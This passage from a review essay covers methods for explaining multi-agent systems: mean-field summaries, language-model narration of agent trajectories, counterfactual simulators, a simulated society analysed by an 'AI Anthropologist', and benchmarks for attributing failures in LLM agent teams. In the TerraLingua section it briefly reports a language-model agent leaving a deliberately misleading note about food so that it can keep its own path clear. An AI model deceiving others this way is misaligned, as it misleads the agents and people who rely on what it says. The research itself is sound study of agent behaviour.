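A compromise between one average and a full map is to average separately over agents with the same number of neighbours. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) similarly groups agents by how many words they know. But the number of neighbours isn't always enough. Mixed Llama populations never agreed on two of the word pairs, though some sparse networks did agree on one of them. This depended on the same neighbours meeting repeatedly, which a count of neighbours doesn't record.

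Of the three repairs, describing groups and averages has the most direct evidence from language models, but the agents chose between only two words, and each population ran on one model. The map would also be hard to draw for an open population.

### Weighting the neighbours that matter

*Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a single average but gives more weight to neighbours that would change the agent's choice more. For each neighbour, the program replaces the average action with that neighbour's action and calculates how much the agent's choice would change. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

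For example, suppose nine neighbours wait and one attacks. Replacing the average with "wait" might change the agent's choice by 0.01, and replacing it with "attack" might change it by 0.91. The attacker then gets 91% of the weight instead of 10%. (The program also adds a small constant to each score, which makes the weights slightly more even.)

Ma and colleagues trained their agents in battles of 64 against 64, then put them in larger battles without retraining. The agents won nearly every battle of 100 a side against ordinary mean-field agents trained at that size, and 32% of battles of 400 a side against opponents trained at that size. In a hunting game, the researchers trained with 20 predators and 40 prey and tested with up to 180 predators and 360 prey. The predators' total reward was higher than with the two competing methods, and changed less as the numbers grew. Random weights did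 worse in battle than a plain average, so unequal weights alone do not explain the gain.

These weights are a limited guide to which neighbours matter. The formula uses only a neighbour's latest action, so two neighbours that have just done the same thing get the same weight, wherever they stand. In the battle that the researchers illustrate, one agent does give high weights to teammates fighting on the front line and to others positioned to outflank the enemy. But the weights measure a neighbour's effect on the agent's next choice, not on who wins the battle.

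Researchers could try something similar with language-model agents by changing which messages an agent reads and comparing its replies. For a thousand agents with ten neighbours each, this would take at least 10,000 extra replies per step, and someone would have to decide which differences between replies matter. Another problem is that ten neighbours that run on the same model and send nearly identical messages will probably get nearly identical weights, so an agent that seems to have ten independent reasons for its choice may have only one.

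### When the inputs are wrong

A group description also needs accurate information about how a single agent behaves in the situation being described. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) tested this with networks of language models that tried to agree on whether claims were true. The researchers measured single agents' responses to 17 claims and registered a prediction for groups discussing four new claims.

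The prediction failed. In one setting, when few agents began with the right answer, a simulation using the original measurements reached a wrong consensus in only 0.1% of runs, while the real groups did so in 75%. The error came from how strongly each claim inclined agents towards an answer, apart from what other agents told them. The researchers had assumed this would be the same for the new claims as for the original ones.

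With the correct values for the new claims, the theory predicted the observed pattern. Replacing the actual network with the mean-field assumption changed the prediction by only about 0.04, so averaging over the agents was a minor source of error. The larger problem was that the models responded differently to new claims than to earlier ones, which could happen even if every agent runs on the same model. Explaining such a population may require measuring single agents again for each new task.

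### Better training and better understanding

Yang and colleagues, Subramanian and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues judged their methods mainly by rewards and battles won. Their results are good evidence that agents can act well using a summary of their neighbours, but none of the three studies tested whether reading the summary helps a person understand the agents. The naming-game studies come closer, since they check whether a group description predicts what the population does by comparing it with simulations. They don't test human readers either.

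Mean-field training could still make some explanations more faithful. An agent trained this way receives its neighbours' actions as fractions, so it might actually follow a rule such as "turn back when more than 60% of the neighbours have stopped". Researchers could test for such a rule by changing only the fraction and recording what the agent does. The rule would be a less reliable description of a language-model agent that reads separate messages from named senders, because the agent might respond to one sender and ignore the rest.

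Researchers could test whether group descriptions help people by adapting Boggess and colleagues' 2022 user study. Some participants would see the shares, types and connections in a population, and others would watch recordings of its agents. Both groups would then predict the effect of removing 200 robots or changing a few of the best-connected ones. Without such a test, the main reason to expect people to find these descriptions useful is that they are short.

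## Language models that explain the trajectories of small teams

In most of the methods described so far, a researcher chose the form of the explanation in advance, such as a chart, a share of the credit or a sentence with gaps to fill. In narration, a language model chooses the form. It reads a record of what the agents did and writes an account in ordinary language.

Supporters of this approach hope it will work in larger and messier systems. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Actions to Words* that sentence templates are brittle, and that rules and decision trees often break down when the environment is complex or partly hidden. A language model needs no new templates for a new environment. It can process positions, rewards and messages together once they are written as text, and it can answer questions that nobody planned for. The program in *Explaining Decentralized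 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* handles three kinds of question, whereas someone using a language model can also ask how a car could have avoided a collision.

Using a language model saves people from writing the explanation by hand, but someone still has to write a program for each environment that turns each state and action into text for the model. Language-model agents need less of this work because much of their record is already text.

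### Describing a trajectory directly

Admoni and colleagues' system, SySLLM, gives the record to a language model with no other aid. A captioning program describes what the agent sees and does at each step, for example that it faces a locked door and moves forward. SySLLM puts the captions from many runs (50 per agent in the simpler games) into a prompt with a description of the environment, and GPT-4 Turbo writes several summaries of the agent's strategy. To choose one, SySLLM converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averages the lists. It picks a summary at a moderate distance from the average, because the closest ones tend to be vague and the farthest tend to dwell on details.

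When a record is too long for the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), the program splits the record, has the model summarise each part, and then has it summarise the summaries. Admoni and colleagues say this makes the method applicable to records of any length. They used it for Crafter, a survival game in which a single run could exceed the window, and experts rated those summaries at least as highly as most of the others. But all nine agents in the study acted alone, so it didn't test whether the method works for large teams.

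If the program splits a team's record by robot, one summary might mention that the flying robot hovered beside the victim, and another that a ground robot was busy at the obstacle. The explanation is the connection between these two facts, but either summary could omit its fact as unimportant. Splitting by time keeps the robots together but can separate a cause from a delayed effect.

To check SySLLM's summaries, graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched a two-minute video of each of eight agents and wrote summaries of their own. SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the students' points, and the students accepted 84% of SySLLM's points, with partial matches counting as half. One point they all rejected was that an agent frequently checked for walls, which would not be visible in a video the way avoiding walls would be.

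The researchers also compared the summaries with performance figures, which is a weaker test. For example, they used an agent's 100% success rate to check the claim that it consistently jumps a gap in some lava. The rate would be the same if the agent walked through an opening instead.

In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the text to a video of highlights. Readers of the text were not significantly better than viewers of the highlights at matching a summary to one of three agents. For one agent, the readers were more confident but not significantly more accurate. An earlier version of the paper, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), quotes a participant who thought the text had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", including a rule to turn right at walls. The agent was a trained neural network and contained no such code. GPT-4 Turbo had inferred the rule from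 the record, and the participant mistook the inference for a fact about how the agent worked.

### Fitting a decision tree first

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested direct description on a team of two agents. A medic rescues victims and an engineer clears rubble on a map of 20 rooms. The researchers wrote the agents' rules, so they knew the correct explanation of every move, which is rare in this field. Under a "search" rule, the agents explore every room before helping anyone. Under a "rescue" rule, they clear rubble and rescue victims as they find them.

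Some moves fit both rules, such as a step east that brings the engineer closer to an unexplored room and to some rubble. In these ambiguous cases, GPT-4 had to identify the agents' strategy from samples of their states and actions. It was right in 60% of cases when the agents were rescuing and in none of 20 cases when they were searching. It described the searchers as rescuers, presumably because rescue teams normally carry out rescues and the samples were not enough to correct it.

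To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues first fit a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an action. Their program records what the agent does in many states and fits a tree to the results. It then lets the tree choose actions and adds the states it reaches to the data, so that the tree also learns from situations its own mistakes lead to. This requires finding out what the agent would do in those new states, so an ordinary log is not enough.

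To explain a move, the program follows the tree down to the action and turns the questions along that path into text for the language model. If the path contains questions about unexplored rooms and none about rubble, the engineer is probably searching. Given these paths, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90% of the ambiguous search cases.

This is good evidence that a language model sometimes needs more than the raw record, even for two agents. A human expert graded the answers, but each percentage comes from 20 cases, and a tree can probably copy hand-written rules more easily than it can copy a trained network. Even so, the tree for the searching engineer chose the right action only 83% of the time. The language model explains the tree, so where the tree is wrong about the agent, the explanation will be too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a match with the agent's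 real decision process, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful.

Usefulness is hard to measure because a test of prediction alone can favour explanations that get the agent's reasons wrong. In another of their experiments, agents followed a fixed route, ignoring victims and rubble. From the samples, GPT-4 predicted the next action in 65% of cases but never gave the right reason for it. From the tree's path, it identified the strategy in 80% of cases but predicted the next action in only 40%.

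In one study, 29 participants predicted the agents' moves significantly better with explanations based on the tree than with direct descriptions, but did not significantly prefer the tree-based explanations. Some noticed that a direct description didn't fit the agent's strategy and still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of some other agent. Participants also couldn't tell which explanations contained invented facts. A person reading about a thousand agents would be even less likely to notice such errors, so relying on readers to catch them seems unwise.

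The tree has a clear advantage for larger teams because the language model reads only one path through it, however long the log is, and identical agents could share a tree. But the tree's questions draw on features that include every agent's location, so a larger team has more features, and each explanation covers only one move by one agent.

### Questioning a simulator

A description of what happened can't establish what would have happened otherwise. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents AXIS, a system that connects a language model to a simulator. AXIS is based on a psychological model in which people favour causes that correlate with the outcome across many similar imagined cases. When a drunk driver hits a tree, for example, people blame the drinking, because the driver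 would probably have crashed even if that tree hadn't been there, but not if sober.

In each round, the language model sends the simulator one of four queries. "What" looks up an agent's state or action at a given time. "Remove" reruns the scene without one agent, "add" puts in a new one, and "whatif" makes an agent carry out a chosen manoeuvre. The program converts the result into text, and the language model drafts an explanation. After ten rounds, or earlier if it decides it has enough information, the language model writes a final explanation from everything so far.

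In one scenario, vehicle 0 is driving in the right-hand lane when vehicle 1 cuts in from the left and brakes sharply to turn right at a junction. Vehicle 2 is waiting at the junction to join the road. Vehicle 0 moves to the left lane, and a user asks why. The paper illustrates AXIS with these queries:

| Query | Result | Language model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| What was vehicle 1 doing at step 40? | It was changing lanes to the right | It was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
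| Remove vehicle 1 | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1 |
| What if vehicle 0 follows its lane from step 40? | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
| What was vehicle 2 doing at step 60? | It was giving way | It had no influence |

The final explanation is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 had blocked its path and slowed it down. When GPT-4.1 explained the same scene without a simulator, it described nearly the opposite of what happened, writing that vehicle 1 had moved ahead, "creating space" for vehicle 0.

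Removing vehicle 1 tests whether that vehicle mattered. The conclusion about vehicle 2 is probably right too, but it rests only on a lookup, because the language model never removed vehicle 2. A reader of the final explanation couldn't tell which claims came from an experiment and which from a plausible guess.

### Scores in ten driving scenarios

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models in ten scenarios. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) describe each scenario in an earlier version of the paper with the same title. Only one has five vehicles, and the other nine have two or three. In five scenarios everyone drives sensibly, in two another vehicle behaves erratically, and in three a vehicle is hidden from vehicle 0. There are 22 questions in all.

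Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with an answer written by the researchers and rated the explanation's correctness from 1 to 5. It also used each explanation and the driving record to choose vehicle 0's final goal and next manoeuvre, each from four options.

| Language model | Correctness without AXIS | With AXIS, best round | With AXIS, all rounds | Goals predicted, without and with AXIS | Next actions predicted, without and with AXIS |
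|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 3.22 | 13, then 16 | 13, then 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 3.30 | 11, then 16 | 13, then 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 3.17 | 10, then 14 | 6, then 14 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 3.85 | 12, then 15 | 13, then 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 3.66 | 11, then 11 | 13, then 11 |

The predictions here are given as numbers of questions out of 22, converted from the published proportions. The "all rounds" column is the average of the scenario scores in the 2025 version, weighted by the number of questions in each scenario.

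According to the published figures, AXIS improved correctness for all five models and goal prediction for four. It improved next-action prediction for GPT-4.1 and Llama but worsened it for DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the longer explanations from o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 confused the judge by mentioning too many causes.

Most of these differences are small. The standard error of each prediction score is about 0.11, or more than two questions, so the falls of one to three questions and GPT-4.1's rise of three could easily be chance. The gains in goal prediction all point the same way, which is some evidence of a real effect, but the five models answered the same 22 questions, so their results aren't independent.

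Llama improved the most, from 6 correct actions to 14, but it started unusually low. The judge predicted 53% of actions correctly with no explanation, and only 27% with the explanations Llama wrote without AXIS. So AXIS helped Llama partly by stopping its explanations from misleading the judge. With the explanations DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote using AXIS, the judge still predicted slightly less than 53% of actions correctly.

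### How the judge affected the results

For the main results, Gyevnár and colleagues selected the round with the best combined scores for correctness and preference, which includes how complete and satisfying the explanation seems. A user could not make this selection, because scoring correctness requires the right answer. When scores are averaged over all rounds instead, Llama's gain in correctness shrinks from 0.45 to 0.03, and DeepSeek-R1 does slightly worse with AXIS than without it. The other three models still improve. Averaging is a little harsh, since the early explanations come before most of the queries. The fairest test would score only the final explanation, because that is what the user reads.

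Claude 3.5 was also an odd substitute for human readers because it often gave low preference scores to explanations that left out exact times and distances, although the prompts had told the language models not to include raw data. This may be part of the reason preference scores fell for GPT-4.1 and Llama. The correctness scores also have a problem, because in the 2025 version the researchers' answer for the first scenario wrongly has vehicle 0 changing lanes left instead of right. Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judges are biased and call for a study with people.

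Prediction scores don't show whether the explanations were correct either. In the last scenario, vehicle 1 stops because of a vehicle hidden behind a building. With AXIS, the judge correctly predicted the goal and the next action at least 93% of the time for every model, yet the explanations averaged 2.3 to 2.9 out of 5 for correctness. The judge also had the driving record, so it could predict well even when the explanation was poor.

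The more worrying failures were in how the language models chose queries. When another vehicle drove erratically, the models seemed to assume that everyone followed the rules of the road, and never tried a query that forced a vehicle to break them. When a vehicle was hidden, they either missed it or treated all the other vehicles as hidden. The assumption about traffic rules resembles GPT-4's assumption that a rescue team must be rescuing. A simulator can correct such an assumption only if the language model sends a query that would expose it.

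AXIS probably helps language models find the right cause when agents behave as expected. The lane-change example is convincing because the language model without a simulator got the cause wrong, and removing one vehicle was enough to correct it. The scores are too noisy and too dependent on the judge to show how large the benefit is.

### From five vehicles to a thousand

Gyevnár and colleagues say it is "unclear how the method would scale" to settings with many more agents, such as warehouses. Several parts of the method grow with the number of agents, at different rates.

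The text grows roughly in proportion to the number of vehicles. An example from the 2025 version uses 172 numbers to describe about six seconds of one vehicle's driving, with a time, two coordinates and a speed at each of 43 moments. A thousand vehicles would need 172,000 numbers. Each simulated run adds another record, so five queries could bring the total to about a million. These counts don't show how accurately language models read records of that length.

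The program includes only the vehicles that vehicle 0 can see. A warehouse robot may see only a few neighbours however many robots there are, so the text could stay short. That is enough if the cause is nearby. But the warehouse manager's afternoon slowdown may begin several aisles away from the robot she asks about, and the text would then leave out the cause.

The number of possible counterfactuals can grow faster. With three vehicles, the language model could remove each of the other two in two rounds. With a thousand robots, ten rounds would cover only 1% of the single removals. AXIS can't remove two agents at once, but doing so would add almost half a million possible pairs. Supporters of narration can fairly reply that a language model doesn't need to try everything, because it can pick out what is likely to matter, such as a car braking just ahead rather than one parked round the corner.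 This is the best argument for having a language model choose the queries. But the failures with erratic drivers are important because the model relies on what usually matters, which will be a poorer guide in an unfamiliar population.

More queries also give the model more results to combine. In its seventh round, Llama often removed a vehicle it had not tested before and based its explanation only on that result. Its scores dropped, then mostly recovered in the next round.

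AXIS can't find some causes however many rounds it runs, because each query that changes the scene changes only one agent. In the blown-fuse example, a language model could remove each of the 256 robots in turn and conclude that none of them mattered. A query that staggered the robots' start times should be easy to add, but Gyevnár and colleagues did not test group queries. The four queries also can't move objects, so AXIS couldn't move the victim to open ground to find out whether the flying robot had learned to hover next to walls.

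Simulation also takes more computation as the population grows, because each query reruns every agent. If the agents act partly at random, one rerun may not be enough, since vehicle 0 might have stayed in its lane by chance. A thousand language-model agents taking 100 steps each need 100,000 model calls per run. Answering one question with five queries, each run 20 times, would take ten million calls. Flint and colleagues avoided most of these calls in the naming game by replaying recorded probabilities, but their agents had only two words to choose from.

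AXIS needs a simulator that approximates both the environment and every agent's policy. This was easy to arrange in the experiments because the vehicles were simulated. A company that runs its own warehouse may have something similar, but in an open population nobody has everyone's policies. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest learning a model of the agents from data, where available. An explanation could then be faithful to the learned model but wrong about the agents, as with Zhang and colleagues' decision trees.

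Gyevnár and colleagues also limited their experiments to questions about the actions of a single agent, reasoning that people often investigate complex systems this way. The manager's question about the slowdown isn't about a particular robot, so the language model would have to work out which of the thousand robots to ask about before it could send a useful query.

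## Language models that read the records of many agents

AXIS answered questions about one vehicle at a time, in scenes with at most five. *TerraLingua* (2026) uses language models to read a much larger record, the history of a simulated society whose agents are born, write notes to one another and die. The researchers call this system the AI Anthropologist. It works only from the logs after a run has ended, so it can't rerun a scene to test an idea, as AXIS can.

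### A society that leaves notes

Each run starts with 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 cells and lasts at most 3,000 steps. All the agents use the same language model, but in most runs each has its own personality scores, such as how dominant or curious it is. An agent starts with 50 units of energy and loses one at every step. It dies when its energy runs out or when it is 100 steps old. At each step it can take one action, such as moving towards food, giving energy to another agent, stealing energy, reproducing or writing a note. It can also send a message to nearby agents.

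The notes matter because they can remain after the agents that wrote them die. Other agents can then read, change, carry off or destroy them. Some notes only list where food is, while others propose rules or claim territory. One run can produce thousands of notes. At about five per agent, that means hundreds of agents, although they don't all live at the same time. The researchers built the Anthropologist because nobody could easily read all these notes by hand.

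### How the Anthropologist reads a run

The Anthropologist starts with the log of a single agent, which lists its actions, messages, memory and observations at every step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tags the log from a fixed list. The list has eight kinds of event (such as conflict), 12 kinds of longer behaviour (such as foraging or altruism), six patterns that the researchers call emergent (such as specialisation), and tags for "none" and "unexpected". For every event or behaviour, the model must give the steps involved, an exact quotation from the log and its confidence from 0 to 10. It merges similar events into one entry and adds a summary of two or three sentences.

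One agent, for example, left a note saying that there was little food in the south. Its private reasoning shows that it wanted to mislead the others and keep its own path clear. Someone who read only the public notes would have taken the note for a helpful warning.

A second pass checks each tag against the log and marks it "pass", "fail" or "revise". This can remove tags that the log doesn't support, but it doesn't recover events that the first pass missed, because the form that the auditing model fills in has no place for them.

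An ordinary program then builds a graph of who dealt with whom. It adds 0.1 to the link between two agents when one sees the other, 0.5 for a message, 1 for a gift of energy, 5 for an exchange of notes and 10 for being parent and child. A theft subtracts 1. The program then finds communities with an algorithm in which agents repeatedly pass labels to their contacts, and those that end up with the same labels form a community. It ignores minus signs at this step, so agents that keep robbing each other can belong to the same community. Because the graph covers the whole run, a community can include agents that never lived at the same time.

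Sonnet then reads the combined logs of each community and applies tags from a second list, such as voting, hierarchy and division of labour. If the logs are too long for its context window, the program splits them into overlapping segments, has Sonnet read each one separately and combines the results.

Finally, the Anthropologist traces the descent of the notes. For each new note, Claude Haiku 4.5 receives the text, what its author had seen, thought and remembered, and a list of earlier notes. It rates its confidence that each earlier note is an ancestor, from 0 to 1. The researchers keep the links that score at least 0.7 and measure the length of the resulting lines of descent. Sonnet also rates how novel each note is compared with all earlier ones, from 0 to 5. The note "Hello, I'm alive!" got a 5 because it came at the very start of its run.

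### When nobody can read the notes

The researchers ran the society five times under each of eight conditions. Besides the main condition, five conditions each made one change: giving agents a memory of 20 steps instead of one, removing their personalities, removing a short passage telling them they could choose their own goals, urging them to be creative, or deducting ten units of energy per note. Another condition combined plentiful food with the longer memory. In the last, agents could still write notes, but nobody could see or use them afterwards.

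These are the averages for five of the conditions:

| Condition | Length of run (steps) | Notes per agent | Longest line of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1,671 | 5.3 | 175 |
| Longer memory | 755 | 2.8 | 200 |
| No passage about goals | 1,590 | 2.3 | 152 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 | 3.7 | 102 |
| Hidden notes | 2,251 | 3.3 | 51 |

The agents urged to be creative wrote 9.6 notes each but neglected food and offspring, and their populations died out after 108 steps on average.

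The researchers conclude that readable notes allow a culture to accumulate. The comparison between 175 and 51 supports this. Lack of time can't explain the lower figure, because the populations with hidden notes lasted longest. The researchers also conclude that a longer memory did not help cultural development, since those populations died sooner and wrote less. But they don't explain why the same populations had the longest lines of descent.

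The length of 51 is also surprisingly high for a society in which no agent could read a note. Some of these links may be real, because an agent can remember what it wrote a moment ago, and ideas can spread through messages. Others may be the model's mistakes. A single false link can greatly increase the length of the longest line, for example by joining two lines of 25 notes into a line of 50. The difference between conditions is therefore better evidence than any single length. The researchers could check the tracing by planting notes whose ancestors they know.

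The tags are harder to interpret. When notes were hidden, communities showed the least collective memory and division of labour, as the researchers expected, but the most cultural norms. The researchers suggest that agents passed on norms through messages and that these norms did not last. This is plausible, but a tag is a weak test of the theory if the theory can explain it becoming either more or less common.

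The Anthropologist found aggression most often among agents with hidden notes when it read agents one at a time, but among those with plentiful food when it read whole communities. Both results can be true because the two aggression tags have slightly different definitions. A simple count of actions supports the first result, since agents with hidden notes stole energy far more often than agents in the other conditions.

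The paper gives no evidence of how often the Anthropologist is right. The researchers say they compared its analyses with human assessments, but they report no results. They acknowledge that a language model can misclassify events. The audit is not a substitute for the human comparison, because it is also done by a language model and may make the same mistakes.

The Anthropologist sorts notes into four roles, and its classifications for at least one of them are doubtful. That role is "institutional structures" that the group uses repeatedly, but the model's prompt includes only each note's name and text, which don't show whether anyone used it. One note in this category welcomes agents to an "energy sharing portal". Notes are plain text and can't transfer energy, so the model classified this one by how it is described. The logs record who read which note, and a program could add this to the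 prompt.

### A signal too weak for any single log

The researchers argue that fixed measures can't capture a society that keeps producing new things, because someone has to choose the measures in advance. Their own list of tags has the same limitation, since they wrote it after looking at early runs and then left it unchanged. The "unexpected" tag helps with strange events in a single log, but some patterns don't look strange in any single log.

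Suppose a software update makes each of a thousand warehouse robots turn back on 12% of its trips instead of 10%. Over 50 trips, a robot turns back about six times instead of five. Chance alone moves this number by about two, so nobody could notice the change in one robot's log. Across all the logs, the robots turn back about 6,000 times instead of 5,000, and chance moves that total by only about 70, so adding up the logs would clearly show that something had changed.

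A reader like the Anthropologist would probably miss the difference between a robot turning back five times and six, because it merges similar events into a single entry. A short summary might not mention the turns at all. A model that then read the thousand summaries would have no counts to add up. One model with one prompt will also tend to make the same omission every time, whereas a thousand human readers might overlook different things.

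The instructions that prevent false claims make this worse. When reading a community, the model must drop any event or behaviour with a confidence below 3, and it needs quotations from two different steps to report a behaviour. These rules are sensible for one log, but they discard weak hints that could add up to strong evidence across a thousand logs.

Splitting long logs can also separate a cause from a delayed effect, as in SySLLM. The model is prompted to look for such effects, for example an agent being friendlier to another that gave it energy earlier. But overlapping segments keep the cause and effect together only if they are close enough in the log.

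Spatial patterns are also hard to detect. Each agent records positions relative to itself, so the same coordinates in two logs usually refer to different cells, and the prompt includes an instruction not to compare them. The Anthropologist would therefore have difficulty detecting a divided town like Schelling's, which would be obvious on a map.

It might be better to have the language model read a sample of logs and propose things to count, and have an ordinary program count them in every log. The program could also draw maps from the simulator's coordinates. The counts would reveal the robots' extra turns, but only if the model proposed counting turns.

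### Finding the step that caused a failure

It is easier to measure how well language models read agents' logs when the question they are asked has a right answer. The best-measured case is failure attribution, where a model reads the log of a failed task and must name the agent and step responsible. Unlike the Shapley value, which can divide blame among agents, failure attribution assigns all of it to one agent.

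*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. The tasks are questions that require research, often on the web. In 126 of the runs, a program assembled a team for the question, and these logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a system with five hand-designed agents, and have logs of 5 to 130 steps.

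The benchmark defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled these by discussion. They did not correct the steps they labelled and rerun the teams, so the labels are judgements about what would have happened.

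Zhang, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o read the logs in three ways. "All at once" gives it the whole log. "Step by step" shows it one more step at a time until it reports a mistake. In "binary search", it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left. These are the percentages it got right without knowing the correct answer to the task:

| Reading strategy | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
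|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

Reading everything at once was clearly best for naming the agent, probably because the model could compare all the agents before deciding. But it named the right step less often than random guessing would. In the short logs, all three strategies did worse than chance at finding the step. Knowing the correct answer to the task raised accuracy to 25.5% for step-by-step reading and 24.0% for binary search.

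An explanation that identifies the right agent but the wrong step can easily mislead. A developer who is told that the web-browsing agent went wrong during a search may rewrite its search instructions, when its mistake was to click on an advertisement 20 steps earlier.

Individual errors may matter less to someone who wants an overall picture. In the long logs, all three strategies correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures. This suggests that the manager of a large population could have a model read thousands of logs and rely only on the totals. The totals are reliable only if the model's errors are not all biased in the same direction, and there is good evidence that many of them are.

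### Why early mistakes are hard to find

Accuracy falls as logs get longer. In the Magentic-One logs with 93 to 130 steps, all three strategies found the exact step almost 0% of the time. Across all the Magentic-One logs, reading the whole log at once scored 43% when answers could be off by up to five steps in either direction. A developer would then have to search 11 steps, which would still save some time.

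Accuracy also depends on where in the run the mistake occurs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs. In its Magentic-One runs, the language model reading the records found the exact step in 52% of cases when the mistake came in the last third of the run, 19% when it came in the middle third and 8% when it came in the first. Early mistakes may be harder to find because a bad plan can look reasonable until the searches that depend on it fail.

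*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem downstream contamination. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agents spend the next steps trying to recover. The failed attempts look much worse than the click. A language model that looks for the most obvious trouble will therefore blame a later step, and reading more logs won't correct this bias, because all the logs share it.

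Sometimes the log doesn't contain enough information for anyone to find the mistake. Who&When records what each agent produced but not everything it had been told. Chen and colleagues estimate that, for this reason, at least 21% of the failures it records can't be reliably attributed. TraceElephant includes the agents' full instructions and inputs. Given this information, a model that could look up parts of the log as needed found the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%, compared with 54% and 17% when it had only the agents' outputs.

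Results from the two benchmarks differ on whether to show the log in pieces. In TraceElephant, a model given the correct answer found the exact step in 28% of runs when it read the whole log at once and in 17% when it read step by step. Chen and colleagues suggest that their longer records overflowed the model's context window as the steps accumulated. Splitting a log can therefore help or hurt, depending on how much earlier text the model has to read with each part.

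### Tracing errors backwards

Several fixes from 2026 give the language model more than a plain log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a program that starts from the step where the failure becomes visible. EMFA uses a language model to work out which earlier steps each step took information from, and follows these links backwards. It then follows them forwards, marking where an error first appears, where agents pass it on and where someone corrects it. It looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and the language model judges whether correcting each one would have saved the task.

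With the same GPT-4o model that did so badly in 2025, EMFA found the exact step in 50% of the short logs and 33% of the long ones, so the gain must come from the method. Several newer language models did no better than GPT-4o when used with EMFA. However, the lead over earlier methods is small. On the long logs, EMFA found 19 of the 58 steps, and the previous best method found 17. EMFA also follows fixed rules about who is responsible, for example when one agent writes a bad plan and another carries it out. These rules may fit this benchmark's labels better than labels made by other people.

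Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues trace errors backwards without asking a language model for its opinion. Their program, SOAP, has a small open model read the log and represents each step as a list of numbers. It compares these with the steps of other failed runs and gives step i a score S(i) for how far it departs from the usual patterns. It then computes a new score:

S̃(i) = S(i) + γB(i)

B(i) is the average score of later steps, weighted by how heavily each draws on step i. SOAP estimates these weights from the model's attention, which measures how strongly the model uses an earlier part of a text when it processes a later part. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much these later steps matter.

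Suppose a wrong click has a score of 5.5, the error message after it 4, and a failed retry 6. On these scores, the retry would get the blame. Suppose also that the error message draws only on the click, while the retry draws 70% on the click and 30% on the error message. With γ at 0.6, the new scores are about 8.4, 7.6 and 6, so the click now has the highest score.

SOAP found the exact step in 48% of the short Who&When logs that the researchers set aside for testing and in 34% of the long ones, of which there were only 29. Passing the scores backwards accounted for 8 of the 48 percentage points, but it added less than half a point on another benchmark. SOAP builds its comparison without labelled steps, though the researchers used some labelled logs to choose its settings.

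### Filtering out normal steps

Another approach is to shorten the log before the language model reads it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, train a network called DuoTrace to compress and reconstruct steps from successful runs. It reconstructs unusual steps badly, so a large reconstruction error marks a step as suspicious. DuoTrace keeps the most suspicious 20% of steps, along with the steps that directly led to or followed from them, and passes these to a language model.

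Across six different readers, this raised accuracy by an average of 11.2 percentage points for the agent and 7.7 for the step. The best of them was CORRECT, a method that draws on descriptions of known errors. These are the percentages that each method got right on Who&When:

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMFA | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
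| CORRECT | 64.3 | 51.6 | 58.6 | 20.7 |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72.2 | 58.7 | 72.4 | 31.0 |
| Repeated replays | 55.6 | 23.8 | 62.1 | 41.4 |

The last row is for FAMAS, a method that reruns the failed task many times and checks which actions tend to accompany failure. It had the best score for steps in the long logs, which suggests that rerunning the agents can reveal things that are hard to find in a single log. But it needs the correct answer to the task, and it did poorly on the short logs.

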